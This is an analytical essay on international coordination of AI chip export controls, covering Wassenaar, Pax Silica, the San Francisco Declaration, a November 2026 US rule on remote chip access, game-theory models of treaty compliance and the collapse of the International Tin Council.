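Before granting an export licence, a government considers what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it. A refusal achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another country. In 1996 a group of states set up the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. The chip industry association SEMI (2026) treats the arrangement as the baseline for chip controls before 2022.

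The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of goods subject to export controls, including some chips and chipmaking machines, and each member writes the lists into its own law. They also tell each other about some of the export licences they refuse. A refusal by one member doesn't oblige the others to turn the same buyer away. The arrangement has a small secretariat in Vienna but no inspectors.

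Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can change its control lists only by consensus. Russia is a member, so it can block a new control even if the other 41 want it. China and Taiwan are not members. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have increasingly adopted new controls on their own and tried to match one another's. In September 2024, for example, the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, but let companies ship many of these goods without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This gave other governments a reason to follow without a treaty or a vote, though the United States judged whether their controls were equivalent.

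### Chipmaking machines since 2022

The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) noted that the controls were unilateral and that their long-term effect would depend on whether other chip-producing countries adopted similar ones. Without similar controls in Japan, for example, Chinese factories might buy their machines there instead.

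In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States, but the three governments never published a text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's older lithography machines in September. In October the United States widened its own equipment controls. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) called this an apparent attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions. Each government still issues its own licences and can change its rules without asking the other two. The three states do not count or share out the machines together, so their alignment falls short of joint supervision.

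The Netherlands and Japan also had less freedom to refuse than this suggests, because US rules can reach foreign goods made with American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that in December 2024 the United States extended those rules to foreign chipmaking machines containing any American-origin chip, and told companies to presume that all chipmaking machines contain one. It exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which already had similar controls, but not exports from South Korea. Governments that align their rules with Washington's can therefore keep licensing their own exporters, who might otherwise have to apply to Washington.

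### American chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues US export licences for AI chips. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for certain chips, roughly up to the level of Nvidia's H200.

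The new policy has several conditions (Federal Register, 2026). Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. For example, if Nvidia shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

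An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip, and that no company headquartered in China may control the laboratory. Testing can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but once the chip is in China, the exporter depends largely on the buyer's reports of how it is used.

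The United States made this change alone. Countries that had restricted their own companies' sales at its request had no vote on whether American companies could sell more. The United States has also negotiated over its controls directly with China, for example when it suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms in 2025. The suspension applied to companies worldwide, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

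### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025. According to VOA (2026), the State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure other countries. The first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Another 35 countries have signed a looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement, on access to AI and digital infrastructure.

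The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thinks the United States chose members for what they can contribute, such as Australian minerals or Gulf energy and money. At least three members have promised investment from their sovereign wealth funds. In return, members get help buying American AI products. But the Council points out that members still depend on outsiders for raw minerals.

When the Atlantic Council assessed the coalition in April 2026, Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important holder states, were taking part only as partners. Neither had signed, and the Netherlands had stayed out despite repeated American invitations. In June the European Commission signed on behalf of the EU. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to work with global partners on AI and supply-chain security. Signing did not transfer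 export licensing to the EU or the coalition, so the Dutch government still decides on licences for ASML's machines.

Much of the money for Pax Silica is still uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, but it still had to work with Congress to allocate the money. It also hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full $250 million would be less than 2% of the cost of the $13 billion plant SK Hynix is building.

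The Silicon Highway, a planned cargo-checking project, is closer to joint supervision. It would begin in Panama, where a computer system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. The system would use cryptography to verify shipments and AI to estimate which were risky. Customs officers could then inspect the risky shipments and let trusted shippers through faster. National law would still govern the officers' decisions.

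In August, the State Department invited applications for up to $50 million to fund the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries, but the public listing put total funding at $0. This may be only a clerical discrepancy, but as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to verify that anyone had received an award or started work. If the project goes ahead, it could help customs authorities maintain a chain of custody for chips in transit, but it would not show what happened to them after delivery.

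Pax Silica is not binding, so members can also join a Chinese initiative. Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves, joined Pax Silica in June and later joined China's rival AI framework. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to choose a side. According to The Next Web's *Pax Silica: US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI* (2026), the draft contained the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" but did not mention China by name. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether the wording would change, and the department declined to comment.

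If the United States did enforce such a choice, it would have to withhold something, such as investment or access to chips, because the coalition has no common procedure for expelling a member. For a mineral exporter like Kazakhstan, which borders China, the American offer would also have to be worth more than the business the country might lose with China.

### What the San Francisco Declaration does

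On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Most of the coalition's members did not sign, and neither did the Netherlands or Taiwan. The ten could not supply a complete set of AI chips on their own because they lack ASML's machines and most of TSMC's advanced factories.

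The signatories mainly agreed on what they want to protect. The declaration, which Tulsa Today reproduces, defines two categories. Sensitive technologies include the goods, materials, knowledge and means of production essential to AI supply chains, if their theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage". Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems, communications networks and digital platforms that these supply chains need. Both definitions are very broad. The declaration does not list specific products, but a government could count AI chips, lithography machines and refined gallium as sensitive technologies.

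The State Department's introduction proposes five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI itself

The signatories resolved to set up working groups, but the declaration gives them no deadlines, staff or budget, and it has no voting rules. The supply-chain group might draft a plan for sharing chips during a shortage, but each government would still have to adopt it.

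The declaration creates no common export licence and gives signatories no right to a share of each other's supply. They can't inspect each other's factories, and no court or panel would settle a dispute between them. They reaffirm that they will cooperate to enforce "our respective policies", which leaves each government free to write its own. Their vocabulary also differs, and the text uses the American term "super intelligence" with a footnote explaining that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

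Such a declaration can still be useful, because governments that agree on which goods are sensitive may find it easier to share information about smugglers or align their licensing lists. Wassenaar's members have used common lists for decades while making their own licensing decisions. But the ten governments have not yet agreed on a list, and the United States showed the next day that it would not wait for the working groups before changing its own rules.

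### The American rule of 16 November 2026

On 16 November BIS released a rule that requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Singapore had signed the declaration the day before. The rule took effect on 19 November (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The US government considers the five countries more likely than others to let chips reach China. The US commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

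BIS will consider each application separately. It will look at how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Singapore could therefore improve its companies' chances by cooperating more closely, but American officials would judge whether it had done enough.

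Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report on who received the chips, how many and how powerful they were, and where they went. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* expects a two-tier market in Singapore, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google could import chips under the exemption while local competitors waited for licences. This favours American companies, though BIS may also find it easier to enforce the rules against them.

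The second main part of the rule applies to data centres worldwide. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but they could rent them in a third country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries under US restrictions, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

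TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 750. That many H100s would draw less than a megawatt, too little for satellites to find reliably.

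BIS must therefore rely on records. Exporters have to find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, and whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS treats this as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. BIS counts the capacity of linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would stay below the limit at every site, unless the sites worked together as one pool. Each exporter would see only its own customer's records, but a chip register shared by several governments could make the pattern easier to notice.

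The exemption for American companies lets a cloud company receive chips in Singapore without the new country licence. The company still needs permission to rent more than the threshold amount of computing power to Chinese customers, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Data centres that already provide a significant amount of computing power to such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as a shopping site's ranking tool.

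Other signatories of the San Francisco Declaration also face restrictions and do not have the same access as American companies. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless they involve only preapproved entities, although BIS presumes it will approve applications. Israeli chip designers cannot become "authorized" designers under the rule, so those without separate approval may have trouble getting advanced chips from a factory. Qatar came under American licensing in 2023, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

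Singapore could not veto the rule. Its ministries said they were carefully studying the details and talking to the United States about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. The government can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, as can companies and members of the public. It can also lobby through diplomatic channels, but the working groups it agreed to the day before have no power to review the decision.

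American courts might limit the rule. BIS used to advise that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore considers it uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. An American judge or Congress could make the final decision, but Singapore or a joint institution could not.

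The United States needs more help from other countries to inspect AI chips. BIS wanted to check shipments at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose server transactions Singapore was investigating. Singapore wanted information from Supermicro, the American server maker it believed was involved. Digital minister Josephine Teo said Supermicro provided very little, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. A joint inspection agreement could have set out in advance what each country had to provide.

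The United States relies on pressure instead. Since October 2022, BIS has automatically considered adding companies to its restricted lists when a foreign government prevents checks BIS requested that involve them. Under the new rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it could respond with import restrictions or further blacklisting. Some governments are strengthening their own oversight. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures could contribute to a joint register, but for now Malaysia decides what to collect and whom to share it with.

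### Talks between the United States and China

China opposes Pax Silica's approach. When journalists asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and criticised closed, exclusive groups of countries. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation, which China presents as a way to share the benefits of AI and coordinate its governance. The proposal does not give other states a right to Chinese chips or a say over Chinese mineral exports.

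The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that many developing countries find the proposal attractive. China can also offer them open-weight models, which already run applications in Asia, Africa and Latin America, but it has few advanced chips to spare.

The United States and China are separately discussing a channel for AI accidents. At their meeting in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to improve communication about AI risks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, talked about how each government could quickly warn the other of a serious AI accident, so that neither would mistake it for an attack. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and VOA reports that the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent also hoped to discuss ways of testing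 advanced models.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left their disagreement over AI chips unresolved. Their earlier meetings that year had produced a $30 billion framework for lowering tariffs and an extension of the trade truce until 10 January 2027. Ng expected them to meet once more at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

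The two governments would use the incident channel to report certain events to each other. The channel does not cover chips, which they argue about in their trade talks, and neither government would count the other's chips or limit how it used them. Regular contact about accidents might eventually make inspections easier to discuss, but so far neither government has offered to let the other into its data centres.

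The United States has also rejected any centralised international control of AI, a position that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, stated at the UN Security Council in September. This would rule out a common body that could overrule Washington on chip exports, but not necessarily shared inspections that the United States had agreed to and could leave. Kratsios did not propose any such inspections.

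At around the same time, twenty countries and the EU called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The countries included Germany, Canada, South Africa, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates also signed the San Francisco Declaration, so joining an American-led coalition has not stopped them from wanting wider oversight. The Indian Express column favours a verification regime for the most capable systems, based on monitoring computing power. The countries' call does not set up such a regime or give anyone authority over chips. The United States, China and India did not sign it. Without the United States and China, an oversight body would have no right to enter data centres in those two countries, which account for about 70% of the electricity data centres use.

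## When a member gains by cheating or leaving

If states agreed to share or inspect AI chips, no court could reliably hold them to it. A state can often refuse to appear before the International Court of Justice, and nobody can force it to accept a punishment if it loses. An analysis of environmental treaties from the UN's food agency, FAO, concludes that international agreements must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying and complying than by cheating or leaving.

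### A model of cheating

Suppose a member earns *c* per period while it complies. If it cheats, for example by running a hidden cluster of chips, it earns *d* per period for the *T* periods until the others find out. The arrangement then collapses, and the member earns its outside option, *p*, in each later period. A member earns more from undetected cheating than from complying, and more from complying than after a collapse, so *d* > *c* > *p*.

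Governments also value the near future more than the distant future. To a member, a payoff in the next period is worth a fraction δ (delta) of the same payoff today. If δ is 0.9, ten units in the next period are worth nine today, and ten units two periods away are worth 8.1.

An income of *x* in every period, forever, is worth *x*/(1 − δ) today. Complying is therefore worth *c*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *d* for the first *T* periods and *p* afterwards, which is worth [*d*(1 − δ^*T*) + *p*δ^*T*]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

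δ^*T* ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*)

The left side shrinks as *T* grows, so slow detection makes cheating more attractive.

If each period lasts three months and *c* = 10, *d* = 14, *p* = 4 and δ = 0.9, the threshold on the right is 4/10, or 0.4. Since 0.9^8 is 0.43 and 0.9^9 is 0.39, the others must discover cheating within 8 quarters to deter it. Complying forever is worth 100 units today, while cheating is worth about 97 if it lasts 8 quarters and 101 if it lasts 9.

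Suppose the member finds a substitute for what the others supply, which raises *p* to 8. The threshold rises to 4/6, or 0.67, and the limit falls to 3 quarters. Inspectors who were fast enough when the agreement began could be too slow a few years later, even if they worked at the same speed.

In practice, the date of discovery depends partly on chance. In the earlier example of chip inspections, inspectors who checked 300 chips each quarter had a 26% chance each time of noticing that 0.1% of a state's declared chips were missing. At that rate, the average of δ^*T* over all possible discovery dates is about 0.70, which is above both thresholds, but only just above the one for *p* = 8. Chips that the state never declared could stay hidden for much longer.

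### What keeps a member in

An agreement is more likely to hold if its members detect cheating quickly, have poor alternatives to it, expect their gains to last and believe the others will respond to a violation. The table shows how much each condition matters by changing one number at a time.

| Change from the first example | Threshold for δ^*T* | Longest time to discovery that still deters |
|---|---|---|
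| No change | 0.40 | 8 quarters |
| Outside option rises from 4 to 8 | 0.67 | 3 quarters |
| Member values the next quarter at 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 0.40 | 4 quarters |
| Cheating pays 20 instead of 14 | 0.63 | 4 quarters |
| The others respond to only half of violations | 0.80 | 2 quarters |

Large unapproved training runs could be detected quickly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside data centre staff would make such runs extremely difficult to hide. This depends on the host state letting the inspectors in.

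An agreement can improve its members' outside options, especially if it gives them chipmaking machines. States also improve these options deliberately. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Beijing has avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips in order to develop its own industry. It is accepting less computing power for now so that it can reduce its dependence on the United States.

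Lasting gains matter because a member can keep a one-off reward after it leaves. If a mining country joins in return for a refinery, the finished refinery gives it no reason to stay, but yearly purchases of the refinery's output would give it one.

A response is credible only if the states that must carry it out are willing to accept the losses it causes them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes a threat that worked. The United States imposed tariffs on steel imports in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The EU then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start.

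The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a much weaker penalty. A country that exceeded its emission limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it had to approve its own limit for that period, so it could insist on a generous one. The other members could suspend its right to trade emission permits, but suspending a large seller would raise the price for the countries that bought permits. States that share inputs to AI would have the same difficulty if the cheater were their main source of gallium.

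In the last row of the table, the others respond half the time, and otherwise the member goes on cheating. If the chance of a response were 40% or less, the member would gain by cheating no matter how quickly the others discovered it. A harsher penalty would help only if members still expected the others to impose it, and Barrett notes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

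### What the model leaves out

The formula treats a state as a single decision-maker whose interests never change, but a new government may not value what the last one signed. Canada ratified Kyoto under one government, and the next gave up on meeting the target. In *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, GZERO Media expects Congress to push for further chip controls and the dispute to continue into the 2028 presidential election. If the United States offered China chips in return for inspections, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the next president would still supply them.

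This uncertainty weakens an agreement even before any government changes. If members see a 10% chance each quarter that the agreement will end for reasons unrelated to cheating, they act as if δ were 0.81 instead of 0.9, and the limit in the first example falls from 8 quarters to 4.

Members also have unequal power. If one has an outside option of 8 and another has 4, inspectors have to meet the 3-quarter limit for the first but could take 8 quarters for the second. The stronger member is also harder to punish. Taiwan, for example, would have difficulty punishing the United States for breaking the rules.

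Inspectors may also mistake a broken sensor or a clerical error for cheating. If every alarm ended the agreement, an honest member could lose all the benefits of membership through bad luck. The other members could instead suspend a violator for a year, giving it 4 units per quarter, and then readmit it. But this milder penalty deters less, so inspectors would have to discover cheating within 3 quarters instead of 8.

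The model's most serious omission for AI is a race in which a short lead could be decisive. It assumes that cheaters lose their advantage once the others respond. In an earlier Lawfare essay, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib warned that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance. Suppose a cheater has a small chance of winning a lead worth 100 units per quarter forever, and otherwise gets 4. If that chance is above about 6%, its expected income after discovery is higher than the 10 units it gets by complying, so even immediate discovery would not deter it.

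Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. But a side that believes it is has a reason to cheat, and the other side has a reason to expect cheating and prepare for it. Even ordinary leads are short compared with the limits in the table. Most estimates put China about seven months behind the United States. If an agreement froze AI development on both sides, a secret Chinese project that kept up its earlier pace could close that gap in less than nine months.

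### Who joins in the first place

How many states join a treaty is a separate question from whether members cheat, since a state that never joins can't cheat. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies the first question with two mathematical models and finds that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. One model predicts how many countries would sign. The other is a repeated game in which a threat of punishment is credible only if the punishing countries wouldn't rather forgive the offender and start again.

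FAO works through an example of the first kind with ten identical countries that can reduce pollution. Each country gains 10 units for every unit of pollution any country removes, but pays the full cost of its own cuts, which is one-eighth of the square of the amount it removes. A country acting alone removes 40 units. If *n* countries sign a treaty and maximise their joint income, each removes 40*n*.

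| Signatories | Income of each signatory | Income of each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

With two signatories, an outsider earns 4,600 whether it stays out or becomes the third member, so it loses nothing by joining. A fourth country would earn 5,600 if it joined but 6,200 if it didn't, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members and achieves only about 12% of the possible gain. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, anywhere from none to all of the countries sign, but large treaties form mainly when cooperation would add little to what countries would do anyway.

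A treaty can include a minimum-participation clause, so that it takes effect only when all ten countries have ratified it. The clause deters a country from refusing only if that country expects the others to keep it. If they do, a country that refuses gets 3,800 instead of 20,000. But if nine have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine would earn 16,600 each by going ahead without it and 3,800 by giving up, so they would gain by dropping the clause. The tenth country would then earn 32,600 as an outsider.

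The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. Barrett finds that this requirement did little to change behaviour. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan joined only after securing generous credit for carbon absorbed by their land and forests, which reduced what the treaty achieved.

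### Why chips differ from clean air

In Barrett's models, outsiders do well because nobody can stop them from enjoying cleaner air. Members of a chip agreement could refuse to sell to outsiders, which would make staying out much less attractive. In the ten-country example, suppose members could withhold 40% of the benefit from outsiders. A country that left the full treaty would then earn about 19,500 instead of 32,600, which is less than the 20,000 it earns as a member, so it would stay.

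The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used exclusion in this way. Its terms banned trade between members and non-members in those chemicals and in products containing them. According to Barrett, countries never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because the ban would have stopped production from moving to non-members. The treaty also paid developing countries' costs of complying. Barrett acknowledges that replacing these chemicals was relatively cheap, which made the problem easier than climate change.

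The number of states also matters. Five or six states control the most important steps in making AI chips, so their situation is closer to three countries out of five than to three out of ten or a hundred. A minimum-participation clause would also be more believable, because an agreement to withhold EUV machines is almost worthless without the Netherlands. The other states could not go ahead without it, whereas the nine countries could go ahead without a tenth. But the Dutch government would know this and could ask for a great deal in return for joining.

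Barrett's result still applies to any part of an agreement that makes everyone safer. If several states slow dangerous AI research, a state that stays out gets some of the protection without slowing its own. Outsiders can also profit when members restrict supply, as Indonesia can when Congo limits cobalt exports and the price rises. An agreement that shares chips among its members is therefore easier to sustain than one that requires members to give something up for the good of all.

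### How long cartels last

Companies that secretly fix prices have a similar problem, because no court will enforce their agreement and each can earn more by selling more than its agreed share. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews a wide variety of cartel studies. The cartels lasted about five years on average, but few lasted close to that long. Many collapsed within about a year, while others lasted a decade or more.

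Cheating broke up some of these agreements, but new competitors and disputes about how to adapt to changed conditions were bigger problems. Likewise, a working Chinese EUV machine, or a new type of chip that made the old quotas meaningless, might threaten an agreement on AI's inputs more than a hidden warehouse of chips would.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) examined why international cartels end. The cartels it studied lasted eight years on average, according to Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency*. Those with a compensation scheme, a plan for handling changes in demand, were significantly less likely to fail. Under one such plan, companies that sell more than their share pay those that sell less. Changes in how much individual companies valued the future also affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. A government in a budget crisis may similarly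 leave an agreement that suits its neighbours.

Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse without any action by the authorities. This finding fits the model, in which an effective threat never has to be carried out. But retaliation may not have caused the collapses, since cartels in trouble probably had more cheating to punish.

Researchers can study secret cartels only if someone discovers them, so these averages may not represent all cartels. Competition authorities also look for cartels, and more cartels ended after enforcement expanded in 1995. Governments sharing chips would not face that risk if they exempted their agreement from competition law. Still, if they expected the agreement to last five years on average, with a 5% chance of ending in any quarter, the time limit for detecting cheating in the first example would fall from 8 quarters to 5.

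### A threat to restrict trade with China

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development, which he described as "pacing" the frontier. He said this would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the Chinese telecom analyst Ma Jihua said American companies "want others to slow down while they keep running".

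*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 6 October 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It says the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives some support to the premise about China. It considers China far less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to accept the 2024 understanding that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

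The earlier numbers can illustrate the proposal, though nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose China earns 8 units per quarter without a deal. It would refuse a deal worth 7 that fixed it in second place. A mutual deal worth 10 would attract it, but the other side would have to discover cheating within 3 quarters. If the threat of restricted trade lowered what China could earn without a deal to 4, the other side would have 8 quarters to discover cheating.

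If China's outside option were only 4, it might also sign the deal worth 7. But it would then gain more by cheating, and the limit would return to 3 quarters. So the United States would have a practical reason to offer equal terms even if it could force China to accept worse ones.

The best reply to Goldstein and Salib is that China may not believe the threat. GZERO Media reports that Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after China retaliated massively and effectively. China can restrict rare earths again, and NDTV quotes the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan as saying that the American AI boom also relies on many data centre components from China. The political scientist Michael McFaul writes in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that cutting most economic ties with China would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade.

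McFaul also argues that China depends more on the global economy than the United States depends on China's. That would make a joint threat by many countries powerful. But each of them would gain by continuing to trade with China while the others stopped, so Washington would first have to solve Barrett's problem among its own allies. A narrower threat would cost less, but the United States already restricts the most advanced chips and has begun to limit Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, so it has less left to withhold.

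The US government has also not decided what it wants from its controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between using them to bargain with China and enforcing them strictly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposes trading chips for Chinese safety commitments. Trump has called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy". According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. China has little reason to make concessions for a slowdown that the US government says it doesn't want.

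A separate objection is that the United States may not need a deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Leading American developers also have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors.

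If these estimates are right, the United States could slow down somewhat and probably stay ahead without threatening anyone. But the estimates rely on limited evidence about how much Chinese developers gain by copying, and those developers might slow down less than ChinaTalk expects. Without a deal, foreign inspectors would also have no access to Chinese data centres, so the United States might learn that it had lost its lead only when a Chinese company released a better model.

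## Five arrangements that broke down

The five arrangements below covered tin, enriched uranium, offshore oil, vaccines and deep-seabed minerals. In all five cases, most of the damage came from governments that acted openly and, in their own view, within their rights, rather than from secret cheating by members, which the compliance model would lead one to look for. Smugglers also weakened the tin agreement.

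### The International Tin Council

Between 1956 and 1989, tin producers and consumers worked under six successive agreements to keep the price within a band. The International Tin Council, based in London, could limit its members' exports, and the manager of its buffer stock could buy tin when the price was low and sell it when the price was high.

The *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)*, which took effect in 1982, set the ceiling price 30% above the floor. When the price fell to the floor, the manager of the buffer stock had to keep buying tin as long as he had money, unless the Council told him otherwise. The Council could limit exports once the buffer stock held at least 70% of its maximum tonnage. Producing and consuming countries each had 1,000 votes as a group, divided mainly by members' output or consumption, and the most important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes cast in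 each group.

*Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory 1990) traces the Council's collapse to the 1960s. In 1965 its members added a second goal, to raise the export earnings of producers in developing countries, and gave the Council the power to borrow against its tin. The United States joined only in the 1970s, and it and Bolivia left before the sixth agreement. Brazil and China never joined. Governments were supposed to pay for 30,000 tonnes of the new buffer stock, but with fewer members they paid for only 20,000.

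In 1981 the world consumed only 85% as much tin as it produced. The International Tin Council nevertheless raised its price band late that year, and in April 1982 it imposed strict export limits. Members then cut their exports by almost 40% for three years. Brazil, which had no limits, increased its exports by more than half in 1984, to over a tenth of the world total. Smugglers in South-East Asia sold about as much as Brazil did. Between 1980 and 1984 the members' share of world output fell from 74% to 52%.

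Export limits become much harder on members as their share of world supply shrinks. To reduce world supply by 20%, members that produce 74% of it have to cut their own sales by 27%. Members that produce 52% have to cut theirs by 38%, or by 48% if outsiders respond by selling 10% more.

The Council tried to make up the difference by buying tin, including 51,665 tonnes in 1982 alone. It borrowed from banks and traded heavily in futures. It had also taken on a currency risk, because most of its financing was in pounds but it set the floor price in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the US dollar. As the dollar rose, the floor went from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985, so a million pounds bought fewer than 100 tonnes instead of 143.

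The pound recovered in the spring of 1985, which made tin cheaper in pounds, but by then the Council had run out of cash and could not take advantage. The tin it had pledged to its banks was also worth less, and many of the banks asked for more security. In May the Council's chairman warned members that it could become insolvent. Canada wanted to lower the floor price, but Malaysia refused and had enough votes to block the change alone.

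On 24 October 1985 the International Tin Council's buffer stock manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say he had run out of money. Auditors put the Council's gross liabilities at £897 million. It owed about a third of this to sixteen financial institutions and the rest to metal brokers. Its holdings and commitments came to about 121,000 tonnes of tin, or eight months of world consumption, which someone would have to sell. By March 1986 the price had fallen below £4,000 a tonne. Thailand closed 40% of its mines that year, and Bolivia eventually lost more than 20,000 mining jobs.

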